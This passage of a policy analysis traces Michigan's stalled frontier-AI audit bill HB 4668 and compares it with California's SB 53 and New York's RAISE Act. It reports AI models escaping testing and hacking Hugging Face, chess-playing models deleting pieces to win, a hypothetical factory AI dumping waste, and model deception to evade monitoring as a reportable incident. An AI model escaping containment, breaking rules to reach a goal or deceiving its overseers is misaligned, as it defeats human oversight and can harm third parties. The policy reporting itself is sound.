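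Some quarterly reports would contain little, and a public account of an unreleased model's abilities could tip off competitors or criminals. Confidential summaries avoid that risk, but then outsiders can't judge whether the company or the state took a warning seriously. Redaction would address many of the secrecy concerns, so the case for publishing something about internal models seems stronger to anyone who expects the most dangerous models to spend months inside a company before release.

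### What became of New York's ban on risky releases

The RAISE Act no longer includes the June version's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. The June text was to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the ban may technically have been in force briefly in March 2026 before the amendment repealed it.

In its place, a large developer can't develop, release or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the state's costs. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the act's provisions a marked departure from California's law, and SB 53 has no equivalent to this one. But the statement covers only names, addresses, major owners and contact people, not whether a model is dangerous. A company that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is a trivial sum for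 a large developer. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so New York's law could become stricter without another legislative vote.

CSIS cites Anthropic's Mythos in arguing for a legal limit on releasing models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations because it could find software vulnerabilities. No authority could then have forced the company to restrict access, and another company might have released the model publicly.

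HB 4668 comes closer to such a limit than either law does now, because it allows injunctions. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act allow only monetary penalties when a developer violates its main duties, although prosecutors might be able to get an injunction under another law.

### Whistleblowers

HB 4668 would protect far more whistleblowers than SB 53, but SB 53's protections are stronger. SB 53 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. A programmer on another team who found evidence of a dangerous model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, whereas HB 4668 would cover that programmer in Michigan.

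A California safety employee, however, needs only reasonable cause to believe there is a danger, and can report it to a manager or to the authorities. If the employee shows that the report probably contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Under HB 4668, the employee must meet the clear and convincing standard, and internal reports are not protected. RAISE has no whistleblower protections, though the earlier Senate print would have protected employees and contractors and given up to $10,000 to each employee who suffered retaliation.

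### Incidents and SB 53's first year

Incident reporting was supposed to be one of SB 53's main advantages over Michigan's bill, but the law didn't cover the first big incident that tested it. OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Wiener called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

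A break-in that injures nobody and costs a few million dollars would usually not qualify as a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

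New York's June text would probably have required OpenAI to report the hack. It defined a "safety incident" to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's definition, so developers in New York now have to report far fewer kinds of incidents, though New York kept its 72-hour deadline, which is shorter than California's. Under HB 4668, OpenAI would have had to report the hack only if it had committed to doing so in its own protocol.

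It is hard to tell how SB 53 has otherwise performed, because incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to start publishing anonymized totals until January 1, 2027. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treated the law's implementation as a series of choices for California to make.

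## Who backed the bill, who opposed it, and why did it stall?

The Michigan Legislature's published text lists Sarah Lightner, a Republican from Springport, as the only sponsor of HB 4668. She could schedule a hearing herself because the bill went first to the House Judiciary Committee, which she chaired.

### Lightner's other AI bill

Lightner also introduced HB 4667, which would create three AI-related felonies. Having, developing, deploying or modifying an AI system with the intent to commit a crime would carry eight years in prison, as would using AI while committing one. Having or developing a system so that someone else can commit a crime would carry four years. Nichols describes the sentences as mandatory.

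In press reports of the hearing, Lightner's quoted reasons are for this criminal-penalty bill, and she left most of the case for HB 4668 to outside witnesses. She gave the example of a grandmother who loses thousands of dollars to a caller playing AI-generated audio of her granddaughter. Prosecutors could already charge the caller with fraud, but Lightner called AI "a digital weapon that deserves its own penalty". This fairly conventional tough-on-crime argument may have made AI regulation easier for a Republican to take up.

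Nichols compares HB 4667 to Michigan's felony firearm law, which adds a sentence when someone has a gun while committing a felony. But that law adds only two years for a first offense and doesn't apply to minor crimes. Representative Kelly Breen, a Democrat from Novi, pointed out that HB 4667's eight-year felony "for any crime" could cover a prank call to a tavern. Lightner replied that the bill was a starting point.

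HB 4668 creates no crimes and covers only very large developers, but some critics made it sound harsher by discussing it together with a related bill that would add prison time for crimes committed with AI. The Mackinac Center objected to the related bill's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that can process data. In the center's critique, Ted Bolema argued that a small business owner who sorted customer records in Excel could face eight years in prison on top of a minor charge. A prosecutor would still have to connect the spreadsheet to the crime, so most owners would be safe, but an embezzler who kept accounts in Excel might not be.

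### The hearing

The Judiciary Committee probably heard both bills on Wednesday, June 25, 2025, the day after Lightner introduced them. MIRS and Nichols give only the day of the week, but the Michigan House's *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) shows that the committee met that Wednesday with Representative Brian BeGole present. BeGole asked a question at the hearing, so it was probably not the September meeting at which the committee voted, which he missed.

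Two witnesses from AI safety groups supported HB 4668. Andrew Doris, a policy analyst at the Secure AI Project in Washington, warned that AI could help with major cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that many experts expected "a much scarier place" within a year. He acknowledged that the largest companies already had safety protocols, but worried that growing competition would tempt them to cut corners unless the law required the protocols.

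Daniel Kroth, a Michigan native and senior researcher at the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, told members that some advanced models that were losing at chess had hacked the game and deleted pieces to win. He also described a hypothetical factory AI that dumps toxic waste into a river to save money, without anyone telling it to.

The chess example is evidence that models will sometimes cheat to reach a goal, but it is weak evidence of how much damage they could do. The factory example is hypothetical, and HB 4668 would cover the spill only if the harm reached the bill's threshold for a critical risk. Doris's forecast has held up fairly well. About a year later, OpenAI's models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face.

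Committee members asked mostly practical questions. Douglas Wozniak, a Republican, asked who would be legally responsible if an AI system reprogrammed itself to commit a crime. Kroth answered that the company that created it "can be held accountable". That may be true under ordinary negligence law, but HB 4668 would add little to that liability because it provides no damages after a disaster. BeGole, also a Republican, asked who would police the developers, and Doris cited the Attorney General's power to seek fines.

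Breen asked about conflicts with federal law, since the Trump administration had signaled that it didn't want states to regulate AI. Doris said his group would support the same bill in Congress, but Congress was slow and some of the risks had already arrived. That is a good reason for a state to go first, but his answer didn't cover what happens if Congress later overrides the law, which was closer to Breen's question.

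### The opponents

The Michigan Chamber of Commerce opposed HB 4668 when the committee returned to it in September. In *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025), the Chamber called the bill well-intentioned but "overly burdensome and impractical", and asked for federal legislation to avoid a patchwork of state rules. It also predicted legal uncertainty for businesses that use open-source tools in good faith.

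The bill poses little direct risk to those businesses. A furniture maker in Grand Rapids that adapts an open model has no duties under HB 4668, because it spends far too little on computing to count as a large developer. A more plausible risk is that a company such as Meta would stop releasing open models because it can't control what other people do with them. But the pressure to stop would be much weaker than under SB 1047, because HB 4668 requires much less of developers when others modify their models.

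The Chamber's complaint about a patchwork of state laws is stronger, and it applies to Michigan more now than when the Chamber made it. New York has now copied most of California's law, so a developer can largely prepare for both at once. HB 4668 would add a different test of who is covered, a different reporting schedule and an audit.

Bolema's critique for the Mackinac Center went further than the Chamber's. He argued that Lightner's bills penalize conduct that is already illegal, such as fraud. That is a fair criticism of HB 4667, but HB 4668 would create new duties for Michigan developers. He also expected class actions against companies that violated HB 4668. Under the bill, only the Attorney General can sue over the protocol, the reports or the audit. An injured person might cite a broken protocol in an ordinary negligence case, but that would fall short of the wave of lawsuits he described.

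Bolema also compared the bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in his first week back in office. The comparison has little to do with whether audits work, but it may have been his most effective argument with the Republicans who controlled the House.

Doris's point about existing protocols partly answers the complaint about burdens, but it is less convincing for the quarterly reports and the mandatory audit, which would have meant new work even for a careful company.

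### Where were the AI companies?

No AI company or national technology trade group appears to have taken a public position on HB 4668, though at least one trade group was following Michigan legislation. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025) testified in Lansing against HB 4388, which would make social media platforms verify users' ages and get parents' consent for minors.

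New York's bill drew much more opposition. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025), CCIA, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress, the Business Software Alliance, the R Street Institute and others wrote to legislative leaders in May 2025, with a month left in the session. They objected that the RAISE Act would regulate developers before they had released anything. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, while OpenAI opposed it. The Secure AI Project, Doris's employer, was one of SB 53's official sponsors.

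The most likely reason companies were silent in Michigan is that HB 4668 never got close to passing. The New York groups wrote their letter a few weeks before a possible vote on a bill, and companies faced no such deadline in Michigan. Their silence doesn't mean they would have accepted a yearly audit.

### Three committees in nine months

On September 10, 2025, the Judiciary Committee voted 10 to 0 to send HB 4668 to the Committee on Communications and Technology. Six Republicans and four Democrats, including Breen, voted yes. The vote is the best evidence that the bill was bipartisan, as Bloomberg Government had described it in July.

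The committee vote is weaker evidence of support than it looks, because the committee did not recommend that the House pass HB 4668. The Michigan House of Representatives' *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) for September 11 records only a recommendation to send the bill to another committee. In the same set of reports, the Judiciary Committee did recommend passing a mental health bill, with only Republicans voting for it. A member with doubts about HB 4668 could vote to send it on without promising to support it later. The tracker LegiPlex lists the step as "Report Pass", which wrongly suggests that the committee recommended passage.

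HB 4668 spent one week in its new committee. The chair, Republican Jaime Greene, was in Israel with a delegation of state legislators while the House still had a budget to finish. On September 18, Majority Floor Leader Bryan Posthumus had the House move all 13 of the committee's bills elsewhere. He told reporters that Speaker Matt Hall's office had asked him to, according to MIRS's *Greene's Committee Stripped Of Bills For Taking Israel Trip* (2025).

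Hall's office did not comment, but a House Republican source told MIRS that Hall had warned members several times not to miss session for trips before they finished the budget. The House had done something similar in July, when it took six bills from Pauline Wendzel's Energy Committee on a day when she missed a vote.

The punishment was unrelated to frontier AI. The other 12 bills covered topics including a state depository for gold and silver, protections for digital asset holders, and limits on insurers' use of AI. The Michigan House's *Journal of the House of Representatives* (2025) for September 18 shows that the House sent HB 4668 to the Committee on Regulatory Reform, along with the social media bill that CCIA later opposed.

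Regulatory Reform took up the social media bill in November. The trackers show no action on HB 4668 until March 19, 2026, when the House sent it back to Communications and Technology, and LegiList's *HB 4668* lists that referral as the latest action. Legislators were still interested in AI. That spring a committee heard testimony on Greene's own HB 5899, which would create a program for approved state employees to try out AI tools and a board to advise on it, according to Michigan Legislative Consultants' *Committee Hears Testimony on AI Legislation*. Her bill is much easier to support because it places no requirements on AI developers.

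HB 4668 probably stalled because Hall and the other House leaders didn't care enough about it. It had one sponsor, an influential business group opposed it, and no comparable Michigan group was publicly campaigning for it. The dispute over Greene's trip explains why the bill changed committees, but a speaker who wanted it could have moved it at any time in the following year. Bloomberg Government had predicted gridlock, and Michigan had a Republican House and a Democratic Senate. Divided control can't be the main explanation either, because the bill stopped in the House, which Lightner's own party controlled.

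### A Republican bill under a Republican president

Like Lightner, Republican Matthew Bierlein wanted states to keep their power over AI. On July 7, 2025, he and Democrat Penelope Tsernoglou sent a letter asking Michigan's members of Congress to reject any preemption of state AI laws (Michigan House Democrats, 2025). They were mainly worried about harms such as deepfakes and scams. Their bills on sexual deepfakes had passed the House 104 to 1, but Republican support for state AI laws did not always extend to audits of frontier developers.

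Republicans in other states introduced bills closer to Lightner's. In Utah, Representative Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, which would have made frontier developers publish safety plans and child protection plans. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate leaders that it opposed the bill and did not think amendments could fix it. The bill failed. In Nebraska, Tanya Storer, a Republican in an officially nonpartisan legislature, introduced a frontier AI transparency bill. As of October 2026, AEI listed California, New York and Illinois as the states with frontier AI laws, and Democrats control the legislature in all three.

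The White House's intervention in Utah suggests that it was willing to pressure Republican legislators over a bill lighter than SB 1047. There is no public sign that it did so in Michigan. Republicans in Lansing could have been deterred by what happened in Utah, but HB 4668 had already gone five months without any recorded action by then. Pressure from Washington probably didn't cause the bill to stall, though it may have helped prolong the delay.

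### Federal preemption since the Senate vote

After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Trump tried to limit those laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws "that require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted by NetChoice, a technology trade group that supports the policy.

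The FTC's part of the order fits HB 4668 poorly because the bill requires documents, reports and audits, and lets developers decide which questions their models should refuse to answer. The Justice Department could more easily argue that Michigan was burdening interstate commerce, since most of the companies the bill would cover are in other states. It would still have to persuade a court.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought each federal move since December 2025 and contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. EPIC is right about presidents acting alone, since an executive order can't repeal a state law. Its claim about agencies is a little too strong, because a binding federal regulation can override state law if Congress has given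 the agency the necessary authority. An FTC policy statement, however, isn't a binding regulation.

Congress could settle the matter, and some of the groups that fought the RAISE Act have asked it to. NetChoice's Amy Bos and R Street's Adam Thierer both signed Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* in January 2026. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording would almost certainly have covered HB 4668. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of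 state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Obernolte and his co-sponsors introduced a fuller bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would set national standards for transparency, incident reporting and independent audits to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Members of both parties in Congress were proposing audits while Michigan's audit bill remained in committee.

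Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. By December 4, 2026, it was one of three major federal proposals on frontier AI, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that none of them would override stronger state laws. None has passed, so Michigan could enact HB 4668 now without contradicting a federal AI statute, though it might have to defend the law in court.

Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel, whose office would enforce the bill, has supported both state and federal action. In May 2025 she joined a coalition of 39 attorneys general against the moratorium, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *AG Nessel Joins Coalition Opposing Moratorium to Prohibit State AI Regulations* (2025). In September 2026 she and 25 others asked Congress to regulate the AI industry immediately, citing recent incidents, according to The Alpena News' *Attorney General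 Nessel calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). These positions are compatible if Congress sets minimum standards and lets states add to them.

### After the 2026 election

HB 4668 will soon die unless both chambers pass it before the legislature adjourns at the end of 2026. Michigan's constitution lets pending bills carry over only from an odd-numbered year into the next. In nearly 18 months, the bill has not had a vote on the House floor.

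In the November election, Republicans lost what *Candidates Square Off In 103rd State House Race* (O'Brien, 2026) had called a "thin majority" in the House. One of the seats they lost was in Jackson, near Lightner's home in Springport, where Jan Maino defeated the two-term Republican Kathy Schmaltz (Saliby, 2026, *Democrat Jan Maino to represent Jackson in state House after flipping district*). The House Democrats' leader, Ranjeev Puri, is the speaker-elect for January 2027 (Glass, 2026, *Michigan’s 2026 election brings historic firsts*).

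Anyone who wants to revive HB 4668 will have to reintroduce it as a new bill. Lightner's party will no longer choose the committee chairs, so the new bill would probably need a Democratic sponsor, or at least a Democratic chair willing to hear it. Democrats have less reason to worry about offending the White House. The Chamber would still object, and AI companies might too if the bill looked likely to pass.
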